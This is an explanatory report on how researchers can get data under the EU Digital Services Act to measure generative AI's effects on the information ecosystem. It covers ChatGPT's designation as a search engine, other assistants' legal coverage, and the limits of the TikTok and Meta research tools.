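# Researcher data access for measuring AI's effects on the information ecosystem

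## What outsiders want to measure and who holds the data

Researcher data access is the set of laws, contracts and technical tools that let people outside a technology company study its records. University researchers, journalists and civil-society groups have long sought this access to social media platforms, chiefly to study misinformation, elections and harm to users. They now have generative AI to study as well, because it writes part of what people read online and answers questions that people used to put to search engines and news sites.

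Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages an automated collector can reach contained text that AI had written or edited. Before 2022 the share was close to zero. Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in 2024. By mid-2026 they appeared on about 40% of US searches, according to Liu (2026) in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*. Many people skip the search engine and ask an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or built-in feature that answers in generated text, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Around half of US adults say they use chatbots, and 24% say they do so daily, according to Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

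A society's information ecosystem is the set of sources, channels and habits through which it produces, finds and judges information. Mansell, Durach and colleagues (2025), in *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy*, use a wider definition that includes "people, practices, values and technologies" and the power relations among them. Their review drew on 1,664 publications and found that, throughout, researchers reported trouble accessing data.

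An epistemic effect is a change in what people know, believe or trust, or in how they check it. It can be good or bad. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes risks, but also AI systems that might improve how people verify information or protect them from manipulation. The paper also separates effects on individuals, which come from direct use, from effects on society, which arise as many such uses compound. This complicates measurement because some standard methods work only for individuals.

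### Exposure, behaviour and belief

Exposure is how much AI-made material people encounter. The figure outsiders can get most easily is how much of this material exists, which can differ widely from exposure. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that in April 2026, fully AI-generated tracks made up 44% of daily uploads to the music streaming service but only 1% to 3% of streams. The comparison is slightly unfair because the uploads are all new, while the streams include decades of older songs. Still, outsiders could not have worked out the share of streams from the uploads, and Deezer needed its own records to calculate it.

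The relation between the two shares is simple:

$$\text{AI share of views} = \text{AI share of posts} \times \frac{\text{average views of an AI post}}{\text{average views of all posts}}$$

The fraction on the right seems to be far below one on Deezer, but it may well be above one among misinformation posts on social media. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of posts that drew the most interaction each month as among misinformation images overall. For video the ratio was 1.25. Interactions are only a stand-in for views, but the example is enough to rule out any general rule for converting a count of posts into a share of attention.

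Visokay and colleagues used links to roughly estimate exposure on the open web. They ranked sites by PageRank, which can be read as the share of time a person clicking links at random would spend on a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages at the most central sites and 27.5% at the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages. The pages people visit therefore probably contain less AI text than the overall 24% suggests. It is hard to say how much less, because people arrive from search engines and social feeds and do not click at random.

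Outsiders who try to measure views directly tend to get only part of the data they need. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 automated TikTok accounts and counted 4.5 billion views on their more than 43,000 mostly AI-made posts, but that count cannot be converted into a share of all views without TikTok's total for the same period. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, examined 10,742 TikTok videos, and Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that 59% of what new accounts saw was AI-generated junk. However, new accounts have no history for TikTok to work from, so what they see may differ considerably from what long-time users see.

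Behaviour covers whether people click on the material, what they ask and what they share. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing records from a representative panel of 900 US adults and found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. Panellists who saw an Overview also clicked less in general and more often ended their browsing there. This last finding is a correlation. Google may show Overviews mostly on simple questions, which might have ended the session anyway.

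User behaviour is also a poor guide to what users were shown. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing and compared posts by the same author. A post that scored 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, drew 1.5% more reactions and comments. The researchers had no view counts, so they couldn't tell whether readers responded more often to AI-assisted posts or LinkedIn showed those posts to more people. LinkedIn could quickly find out from its own data.

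Logs record events, such as a page appearing on a screen or a person clicking a link, but not what people believe. If an AI summary gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote and a user reads it and closes the tab, the log is the same whether she believed it, already knew the right date, or called the town hall to check. Conversations with assistants reveal a bit more, since users sometimes write what they think, but those users are an unrepresentative sample and the record stops when the chat ends. In the LinkedIn study, engagement rose with AI writing, which on its own would suggest that readers are happy, but the surveys that Wu and colleagues cite find people worried about low-quality AI posts.

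Researchers have to ask people what they believe. They usually put the same questions to the same people at two dates, link each person's answers to a record of what that person saw, and check whether those who saw more AI-generated material changed their answers more. This method is weak because people choose what they read. Someone already drifting towards a view will look for material that supports it, so exposure and belief will be correlated even if the exposure had no effect.

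An experiment removes this problem by assigning exposure at random. Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran one on search behaviour, described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. Participants were randomly assigned to see either ordinary Google Search or a version from which the extension removed AI Overviews as the page loaded. Agarwal and Sen report in the online magazine ProMarket that an Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches with no click by 34.5%. Because assignment was random, the kind of question people asked cannot explain the difference.

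The same design can measure belief if the researcher also quizzes both groups before and after. It is limited, though, in measuring the societal effects mentioned earlier. If AI summaries change what newspapers can afford to report, they change the information everyone gets, including the group whose browsers hide the summaries, so no unaffected group remains for comparison.

### From voluntary access to a legal duty

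Until recently, outsiders had platform data because companies chose to share it, often through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to request data from a service. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, divides this history into three periods. In a keynote that Bruns (2026) wrote up in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, she described a time before APIs, a time when platforms offered them voluntarily, and a "post-API" time when platforms withdrew them.

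Twitter, now X, ended its free research API for academics in 2023. The next year Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers widely used to follow public posts. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that demand for independent evidence has since outgrown the means of producing it. The AI boom has raised new questions for researchers while also making platform data harder to get. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that platforms have restricted their data partly to stop competing AI companies from training on it without permission.

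In discussions with Pierri and colleagues, some companies proposed a substitute in which researchers would state their hypotheses and the platform would test them. This would put the platform in charge of a study of itself and limit researchers to questions about data they already suspected existed.

The EU took a different course with its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. The Act sets its strictest rules for designated services, the platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has put on a list. Article 40 requires these services to give researchers data to study systemic risks, the society-wide harms that the Act names, such as damage to elections, civic discourse or media pluralism. The duty has applied to publicly accessible data since 2023, but the Commission adopted the detailed rules on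 internal data only in July 2025, and the portal for applications opened that October, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). Assistants were not on the list at first. That changed in part in August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

The law already affects what data companies share for free. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that X now offers free research access only in the cases the DSA specifies and charges for data otherwise, while TikTok asks researchers to apply and the smaller network Bluesky keeps an open API. Outside the EU, Britain passed an act in 2025 that allows the government to set up a researcher-access scheme, and US senators have reintroduced a bill on researcher access, but Boutopoulou describes neither as having a working system yet.

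### Four routes to the data

Publicly accessible data is what anyone can see on a service's interface without special permission, such as public posts and their like counts. Article 40(12) of the DSA requires designated services to give qualifying researchers access to this data. Services often do so through a research API, which approved researchers can query with code.

Vetted access under Article 40(4) covers internal data that a service does not publish, such as records of which posts its ranking system showed to which users. A Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that applies the DSA, must first approve the researcher for a single project. According to Bruns's account of the Weller keynote, no application had succeeded by mid-September 2026.

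The AI labs' own programmes are voluntary, and each company sets the terms on which outsiders can study the use of its assistant. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has run a pilot of this kind.

Independent collection requires no cooperation from the company. Researchers copy public pages with a program (scraping), put test questions to assistants, install extensions in volunteers' browsers, or ask users to request their own records and share them (data donation). These methods capture only what a page displays or a volunteer can supply, so they cannot give totals for a whole service.

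### Five questions and the records that would answer them

The following questions cover exposure, behaviour and belief. Those on elections and beliefs match concerns in the Forum on Information and Democracy's (2026) background report on AI, which has sections on persuasion and electoral integrity.

| Question | Record needed | Who holds it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of posts does AI make? | A random sample of all posts from a stated period, with their full text, images or video | The platform; commercial data firms hold partial copies | Publicly accessible data; scraping |
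| What share of views do these posts get? | Views of each sampled post, and total views on the service in the same period | The platform | Publicly accessible data for posts that display a view count; vetted access for totals |
| How many visits do news sites lose to AI summaries? | Searches with and without a summary, and the clicks that followed; visits to news sites by origin | Google; the news sites; users' own browsers | Browser extensions and panels; vetted access to search logs |
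| How accurate are assistants' answers on elections? | Answers to a fixed set of test questions; the questions that real users ask and the answers they get | Anyone can collect test answers; the AI company holds real conversations | Independent testing; the labs' programmes; data donation; vetted access where the assistant is a designated service |
| How do users' beliefs change? | Survey answers from the same people at two dates, linked to what each of them saw or asked | The researcher holds the answers; the platform or AI company holds the logs | Data donation or a browser extension combined with a survey; randomised experiments |

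Outsiders are best placed to measure the share of posts written by AI, since the posts are public, but the result depends on which posts they count. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026, but on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Outsiders also need a fair sample. Official interfaces do not always return what ordinary users see (*Platforms' Research API Data Access*, 2026), and many researchers now buy data from firms that collect it in bulk. Wu and colleagues got the LinkedIn posts they scored from one such firm, and Liu got archived Google results from two others.

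Outside researchers usually can't calculate a share of views because they lack the denominator, the total views on the service in a given month. Scraping can collect the view count under a video, if the service displays one, but it can't find that total.

The experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides only part of what is needed to estimate how many clicks news sites lose. If AI Overviews appear on 40% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 40%, total clicks fall by 16% (0.4 × 0.4), provided that those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks per search as the rest, which may not be true. Overviews may also be rarer or more common than average on the searches that used to bring readers to news sites. Researchers could settle both points with Google's logs. AI assistants cause a further loss because they send fewer people to other websites. Liu cites research in which a referral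 to a website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

Anyone can measure how often an assistant gets a set of election questions wrong, for example by asking when the polls close and checking the reply against the official notice. Working out the error rate voters encounter also requires knowing how often users ask each kind of question, and only the AI company knows that. For example, an assistant might get 5% of polling-hours questions and 30% of postal-ballot questions wrong. Its overall error rate would be 7.5% if nine in ten users asked about hours and the rest about postal ballots, and 27.5% if those proportions were reversed. These numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic enough to matter. A tidy test set also leaves out users' badly phrased questions, follow-up questions and mentions of their own politics.

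Changes in belief are the hardest to measure, because the researcher has the survey answers, the company has the logs, and someone has to match them person by person. If the company did the matching, it would learn what its users told the researcher. It is usually simpler to ask users to answer the questions and share their own records.

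## Checking which services must give researchers access

Before writing a request under the DSA, a researcher must check that the European Commission has designated the service and that the designation covers the feature under study. The first check takes a minute, but the second has become harder as companies build AI into search engines and social networks, and lawyers disagree about the answer for ChatGPT.

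### The threshold and the list

The threshold of 45 million monthly users is a tenth of the EU's population, according to Peers, and companies count their own users. Search engines must publish their average EU user numbers at least once every six months, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The Commission reviewed the threshold in November 2025 and found no reason to change it, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a notice from UKE, the Polish telecoms regulator.

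Whether a service meets the threshold can depend on what the company counts as use. The European Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, shows that the online shop Zalando has 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business, well above the threshold, and 26.8 million for content from third parties, well below it. Peers reports that Zalando challenged its designation in the EU General Court, lost in September 2025 and has appealed.

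The list has 25 platforms and three search engines. The platforms include YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, LinkedIn, Reddit, Snapchat, Pinterest, WhatsApp and Wikipedia, and most of the others are shops, app stores and pornography sites. The search engines are Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and, since August 2026, ChatGPT. The list covers social media well, though it omits Bluesky, and it has gaps elsewhere. For example, it leaves out Deezer, whose records showed how few people play AI-made music. Researchers can use what such companies choose to publish, but Article 40 doesn't entitle them to more.

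A service can also leave the list. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025, and its extra duties lapsed four months later. A similar change could affect a long study of LinkedIn, which reports 45.2 million logged-in users, just above the 45 million threshold, plus 132.5 million visits from people who had not logged in. The DSA covers systemic risks "in the Union", so it is of little use for studying how AI summaries affect American voters, even though the same companies run the services.

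### How ChatGPT became a search engine

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. The Commission then began to assess whether it could designate the service. In February 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that she hoped to finish by the end of March, according to *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (Stieffatre, 2026). The assessment took until 31 August. By then OpenAI had declared 159.1 million search users, more than Bing (119 million) but far fewer than Google Search (364 million).

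The number has since grown to 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, 54% more than a year earlier, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI counts only its "online search features" and warns readers not to use the figure for anything except DSA compliance. Because it leaves out other use, the figure is a lower bound on how many Europeans use ChatGPT, and it would be a poor denominator for a study of how many people get their news from ChatGPT.

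The legal basis is Article 3(j), which Pinsent Masons quote in full. It defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries on any subject "to perform searches of, in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language, and returns results "in any format" in which information related to the request can be found. The phrase "in any format" helped the Commission most. As Mast (2026) points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, it means that a search engine need not produce a list of links, so a paragraph of generated prose can count as a result. The Commission's published reasoning is very short. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search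 engine.

The weakest point in this reasoning may be the word "intermediary". The DSA's drafters had in mind services that pass on or store other people's content, but a chatbot writes its own. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the Act's three main categories: transmitting data, storing it briefly to speed up delivery, and hosting it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) respond in *Between search and platform* that search engines are hosting services because they keep users' queries to work properly, and that ChatGPT does the same with users' prompts. No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) appeared in February. A court may not do so soon, because OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description, according to Olaizola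 Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead of a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this would have given OpenAI an advantage, because platform law shields companies from liability for what their users upload, and the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are someone else's content. The label matters less for researchers because Article 40 applies to both large platforms and large search engines, but it does affect which parts of the product the designation covers.

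OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027" in the Commission's words. As of early December 2026, researchers cannot yet demand anything from OpenAI under Article 40, and they are unlikely to get data in the first week of January either. Mast notes that nothing happens automatically if OpenAI misses the deadline. The Commission would have to act, and its record suggests that this takes a while. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, began investigating it that October and fined it in May 2026. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing such proceedings.

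### Whether the designation covers conversations

ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, using only what its model learned in training. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission before the designation whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

Under the narrow reading, which Stan takes from Politico's reporting, the designation covers retrieval but not most conversation. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, although false or slanted claims could do more harm there.

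The Commission's past practice gives this reading some support. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its messaging service. WhatsApp reached the threshold through Channels, its public broadcasting feature, according to PPC Land. But Vermeulen and Lemoine also observe that the ChatGPT decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. Outsiders can't check this, because the Commission's list still marked the decision's text as "not yet available" in November. The list has the same note beside Temu's designation, which is more than two years old, so researchers may be making their first requests to OpenAI without having read the ChatGPT decision.

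Lorente and Gardhouse argue for wider coverage, holding that the whole of ChatGPT is a search engine. ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, so a user can't tell in advance whether a question will count. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore think it fair to include everyone who uses it. They also argue that even a model with no web access does a search engine's job, since it answers open questions from patterns it took from much of the internet. This last argument seems a stretch, because Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and a model that answers from its training visits none. Article 3(q), which defines a search engine's users, also refers to "indexed" information. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge the difficulty and reply that models retrieve facts from their parameters in a way that works like an index. Mast more cautiously calls chatbots a kind of search engine only to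 the extent that they search the web and use what they find.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be a related system of the search function, even if it isn't a search engine itself. Under Article 34, a designated service must assess systemic risks that arise from its design, from its "related systems", or from the way people use it. In its announcement, the Commission left room for this argument by claiming investigative powers over the functions behind the new services and "where applicable, any related system".

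For researchers this is probably the more useful argument, because the right to internal data under Article 40(4) depends on those same risks. An approved project must help to detect or understand a systemic risk under Article 34, or to judge what the company has done to reduce it. If the chat counts as a related system, a project on how ChatGPT discusses elections fits, whether or not the chatbot searched the web. OpenAI could reply that "related systems" means the software that supports search, such as the software that ranks sources, and that ordinary chat is a separate product. That would be hard to maintain, because the same chatbot produces search answers and ordinary chat answers in the same window.

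Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of prompts. If that still holds and the narrow reading is adopted, researchers would not get access to more than half of all prompts. People probably ask for facts and recent news in the prompts that trigger a search, and for advice or argument in many of those that don't, so the missing prompts would differ from the rest. Researchers would also get incomplete conversations. A user might ask who is standing (search), then which candidate is better on housing (no search), then when the polls close (search), and a researcher would receive the first and last answers without the one most likely to affect a vote. Any update that made ChatGPT search less often would also shrink the data that the law covers, whatever OpenAI's reason for the update.

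### What counts as public in a private chat

Article 40(12), the rule on publicly accessible data, is easiest to apply to a social network, where anyone can read the public posts. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which writes each answer for one person and keeps the exchange in that person's account.

Recital 14 of the DSA explains that a platform spreads information "to the public" when it makes the information easily accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people, without any further step by the person who supplied it. Lorente and Gardhouse apply this test to ChatGPT and find that custom GPTs mostly meet it, but prompts do not. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files, and any registered user can search for the public ones. A researcher could therefore catalogue the custom GPTs that offer election or health advice, but couldn't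 see what anyone asked them.

Shared conversations are a borderline case. A ChatGPT user can create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can open it, but ChatGPT has no public directory of these links. Researchers could gather the links that people post elsewhere, but they would get conversations that somebody found funny, alarming or impressive enough to share, which are a bad basis for estimating how ChatGPT normally behaves.

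Advertising will add another kind of public data. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation, and Article 39 will require it to publish a searchable record of them. According to PPC Land, the record must include each advert's content, advertiser, dates, main targeting settings and reach. Advertisers on ChatGPT also supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where they want their adverts to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish these hints for each advert, but expects that the company may object. The hints would show which subjects companies pay to advertise beside, such as a health worry, but not what ChatGPT told the user.

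It is less clear whether answers that anyone could obtain by asking count as publicly accessible. If they do, Article 40(12) might protect a researcher who uses a program to send ChatGPT thousands of test questions. Otherwise, the researcher depends on OpenAI's terms of use. In both cases, the researcher would see only the answers to their own questions. Records of what real users asked and were told are internal data, which researchers can get under the DSA only through vetted access.

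### The other assistants

No other assistant has its own entry on the Commission's list, but several fall partly under the DSA because they run inside a service the Act covers. According to Stieffatre, the Commission indicated in October 2025 that the Act could apply to large AI models built into a designated service. A Commission source told her that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, "as Grok is". The table applies that approach to the list as of 6 November 2026.

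| Assistant | Where people use it | Designated service | Claim to data under Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Its own site and apps | ChatGPT, since August 2026 | From January 2027 for search; disputed for chat |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google Search | Google Search, since April 2023 | Strong |
| Grok | X | X, since April 2023 | Strong |
| Grok | Its own site and app | None | None |
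| Meta AI | Facebook and Instagram | Both, since April 2023 | Probable, but untested |
| Meta AI | WhatsApp | WhatsApp, since January 2026, for Channels | Doubtful |
| Gemini | Its own site and app | None | None |
| Claude | Its own site and apps | None | None |

Google's AI features are legally the easiest case because AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational version of search, present results within a search engine that the Commission designated in 2023. The Italian communications regulator, AGCOM, treated them as part of that search engine in April 2026. Acting as Italy's Digital Services Coordinator, it referred Google to the Commission and asked for a formal assessment of both features, according to Pollina's (2026) Reuters report, *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*. The referral followed a complaint from FIEG, the Italian federation of newspaper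 publishers. FIEG argued that the summaries keep readers from clicking through to news sites, which threatens smaller and independent outlets most, and that users can't easily check false statements in them.

AGCOM asked whether Google had breached its duties on systemic risk, media pluralism and algorithmic transparency. Agarwal and Sen's browser-extension experiment gives good support to the first half of FIEG's complaint. But because its volunteers were American, it can't show how much traffic Italian newspapers have lost, or whether small ones have lost more. Answering those questions would require Google's records of Italian searches. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch has already turned to Article 40(4) for its own investigation of Overviews and news sites. The Commission had listed no new step against Google Search by 6 November, six months after the referral. The most recent entry was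 an October 2025 request for information.

The Commission has gone further with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's AI company, by opening an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026. Because the Commission has already used its DSA powers on an assistant inside a social network, X should find it difficult to argue that Grok's activity there is outside the Act. Grok also has more public data than other assistants, because its replies to users who tag it in posts are as visible as any other post on X. Private conversations with Grok on X are internal data. Conversations on Grok's own site and app belong to a service that the Commission has not designated.

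Meta AI is split in a similar way, but there is less evidence because the Commission's list does not mention it by name. Facebook and Instagram each have 259 million monthly EU users, and an assistant inside them should fall under the DSA on the Commission's reasoning of October 2025. But WhatsApp's designation rests on the 51.7 million people who use Channels, and someone who asks Meta AI a question in a WhatsApp chat is not using Channels. Lorente and Gardhouse also report that Meta has introduced features that let users share their chatbot conversations publicly. Those conversations would be publicly accessible in the ordinary sense, although researchers would again see only what users chose to share.

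Neither Google's Gemini app nor Anthropic's Claude is on the list. Both can search the web, so the Commission's reasoning on ChatGPT would apply to them too, and Mast expects more chatbots to follow once they pass the threshold. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a note by the British law firm Burges Salmon, gives companies with such products the same warning. But the Commission designated ChatGPT ten months after OpenAI first published a figure above the threshold, and the duties begin four months after designation. At the same pace, if Google declared 45 million EU users for the Gemini app today, researchers would have no right to its data until early 2028. For now, studies of how people use Gemini or Claude rely on what Google and Anthropic offer voluntarily or on what users and testers can collect.

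### The AI Act, Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives outside researchers no right to usage data. OpenAI's duties under it include managing risks and documenting its models. Regulators and companies that build on a model can obtain technical documentation, but this describes the model and doesn't record what people asked it or what it told them. Mast suggests that the AI Act deals with risks from the model and the DSA with the service as people use it. Anyone studying effects on knowledge and belief needs evidence about how people use the service, so the DSA is the law to use.

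The AI Act may still have helped researchers indirectly. EU lawmakers wrote in the Act's Recital 119 that the DSA's rules should apply in a "technology-neutral" way, and gave the example of a chatbot that searches all websites and combines what it finds into one answer. Lorente and Gardhouse relied on this passage to argue for designating ChatGPT. The Commission did not mention the passage in its announcement, but may have done so in its decision, which has not been published yet.

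Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows for a scheme to give researchers access to data for online safety research, but the government has yet to create it. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, a publicly funded group whose report Boutopoulou led, wants an independent body to pass platform data to researchers. The government would first have to decide how to run and fund that body, and how it would deal with the platforms. The taskforce recommends clearer guidance on scraping for research in the meantime, and legal protection later for researchers who scrape. Once created, the scheme might still be narrower than the DSA, because "online safety" plainly covers harm to children but may not cover the traffic that newspapers lose to AI summaries, which the DSA covers under media pluralism.

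The United States has no comparable federal duty, as the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act is still a bill. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta AI are all American, but researchers studying how these assistants affect Americans have fewer legal rights to the data than those studying Europeans.

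## Collecting public data from platforms

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two data rights. The right to publicly accessible data, in Article 40(12), should be the quicker to use, because researchers apply directly to the company without needing a regulator's approval first. But the company judges the application, and it also decides in practice which of its data count as public, since the DSA does not define the term. These two powers cause most of the problems with Article 40(12).

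### Who can apply and what they must show

Article 40(12) requires designated services to provide the data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project, be able to protect the data, and show that the project needs the data and the period requested. They must also use the data for research that helps to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU. Only applicants for internal data must be affiliated with a research organisation, so non-profit bodies and individuals without an institution can use Article 40(12).

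X read these conditions much more strictly, and the resulting dispute produced the most detailed guidance so far. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision the next month, and Marsh and Seiling (2026) examined its reasoning in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. The Commission held that X could not reject researchers for lacking an affiliation or living outside the EU, and that charging them for access unlawfully restricted their research.

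Marsh and Seiling describe a researcher in the US who collects posts about influence campaigns against elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that she was outside the EU, that she was studying how people misuse X rather than how X works, and that many of the posts she collected had nothing to do with the EU. The Commission rejected all three arguments. It accepts studies of how people use a service, and it accepts material from elsewhere if this helps explain a risk in the EU. By the same reasoning, a researcher tracking AI-generated campaign videos could include American elections if she can explain how they help us understand European ones. It is still unclear whether everything a researcher later publishes from the data must also concern risks in the EU.

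Even researchers who met the conditions had little chance of approval from X. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and approved none. It told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application over a different one. It gave applicants two weeks to reply but sometimes took more than a month itself. X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024, but the rates for other months are redacted, so this one may not be typical.

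*X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker to which applicants send their correspondence with platforms. None of the tracked applicants to X got direct access. Applicants with a grievance are probably more likely to send in their correspondence, but a working procedure would have produced at least a few approvals.

### What the official tools offer

Meta and TikTok have the most developed tools. TikTok's Research API covers public videos, accounts and comments. The Meta Content Library covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and researchers can browse it on a web page or query it through an API. *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, by Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen, compares the limits on the two tools, based mostly on company documentation consulted in January 2026.

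| | TikTok Research API | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts covered | Public accounts of adults, whatever their size | Public accounts with at least 100 followers |
| Requests | 1,000 a day | 1,000 in any seven days |
| Records | 100,000 a day | 500,000 in any seven days, with a separate cap of 500,000 comments |
| Delay before new material appears | Up to 48 hours | Up to four days for new accounts |
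| View counts | Up to ten days out of date | Refreshed about daily for recent posts that are still gaining views, otherwise every five to seven days |
| Fields returned per post | 32, against 186 sent to a web browser (2023 count) | 100, against 236 sent to a web browser (one Instagram post) |
| Posts that later disappear | The researcher must refresh the data at least every 30 days and delete what has gone | The researcher must delete the posts on lists that Meta sends out |

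These quotas are ample for some studies but far too small for others. A sample of 10,000 TikTok videos is plenty for estimating what share of posts AI made, and it would use a tenth of one day's allowance. Comments are much harder to collect. The ten most commented posts in Bekavac and Mayer's data each had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments, so collecting the comments on two or three of them could use up Meta's weekly cap. The quotas also rule out following many users' feeds, because one account's feed showed 200 to 300 posts in an hour of scrolling.

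Both companies generally require researchers to analyse the data in an environment that the company controls or approves. Researchers often need approval for their code, can use only certain software by default, and must submit results for review before taking them out. To run an AI detector on the posts, they would first have to get it into that environment. TikTok also asks to see publications in advance.

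Restrictions on combining data may matter even more. Meta forbids researchers to link its data with other datasets without written approval, and TikTok prohibits combining its data with outside information about a user or device. These rules prevent researchers from matching survey answers about beliefs to what each person saw, unless users provide their own viewing records.

X has had no comparable research tool. The access it offered under the DSA matched its "Pro" tier, which anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that selling this access weakened X's argument that confidentiality prevented it from sharing more, because data anyone can buy can hardly be too sensitive for researchers. The Commission also found X's quotas too small.

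YouTube's researcher programme, which opened in 2022, gives approved academics a larger quota on the data interface that app developers use. They can collect public details such as titles, descriptions and view counts. The programme was built for universities, so its eligibility rules are narrower than those of Article 40(12) of the DSA. A non-profit group would need to apply under the DSA instead.

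### How much of what users see the tools return

Bekavac and Mayer tested the TikTok and Meta tools by comparing them with real feeds. They ran two sock-puppet accounts, which a program operated as if it were a human user. One scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, before the US presidential election, and the other through TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, before the German federal election. A language model identified political posts and the program liked them, so that the feeds would show more of them. The program saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, including fields that never appear on screen. It collected over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours.

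Bekavac and Mayer then looked for the same posts through the official tools between March and June 2025. This was simple for TikTok because the Research API accepts video IDs. Meta gives posts different IDs in its library, so they had to search for each creator and then for the caption, and manually check posts that had no caption or shared one with others.

They report that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and about 50% of the Instagram posts. Both figures need some unpacking.

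The Instagram figure dates from when researchers had full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Smaller accounts had posted 49.35% of what the sock puppet saw. Meta lowered the cut-off to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later, which would exclude 11.45% and 2.47% of the same posts. The "half" that Bekavac and Palmieri still quoted in July 2026 is therefore out of date, although posts can still be missing from Meta's library for other reasons. It does show how much researchers' access depends on a cut-off that Meta can change at any time.

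Most of the missing TikTok posts were probably no longer on the platform. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the videos again on 4 March 2025, only 76.66% were still online, close to the 75% that the Research API returned. They say they cannot tell how much of the loss each cause explains, because the platforms give no reason when a post is unavailable. But if the two figures are comparable, the Research API returned nearly everything that an ordinary user could still have found by then.

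Other audits suggest that TikTok's tool also leaves out material that is still public. Bekavac and Mayer cite two from 2025, by Pearson and colleagues and by Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, which between them found missing public posts, accounts omitted without explanation, and inconsistent metadata. Pearson and colleagues also found that the Research API's engagement figures were often well below those on the live site.

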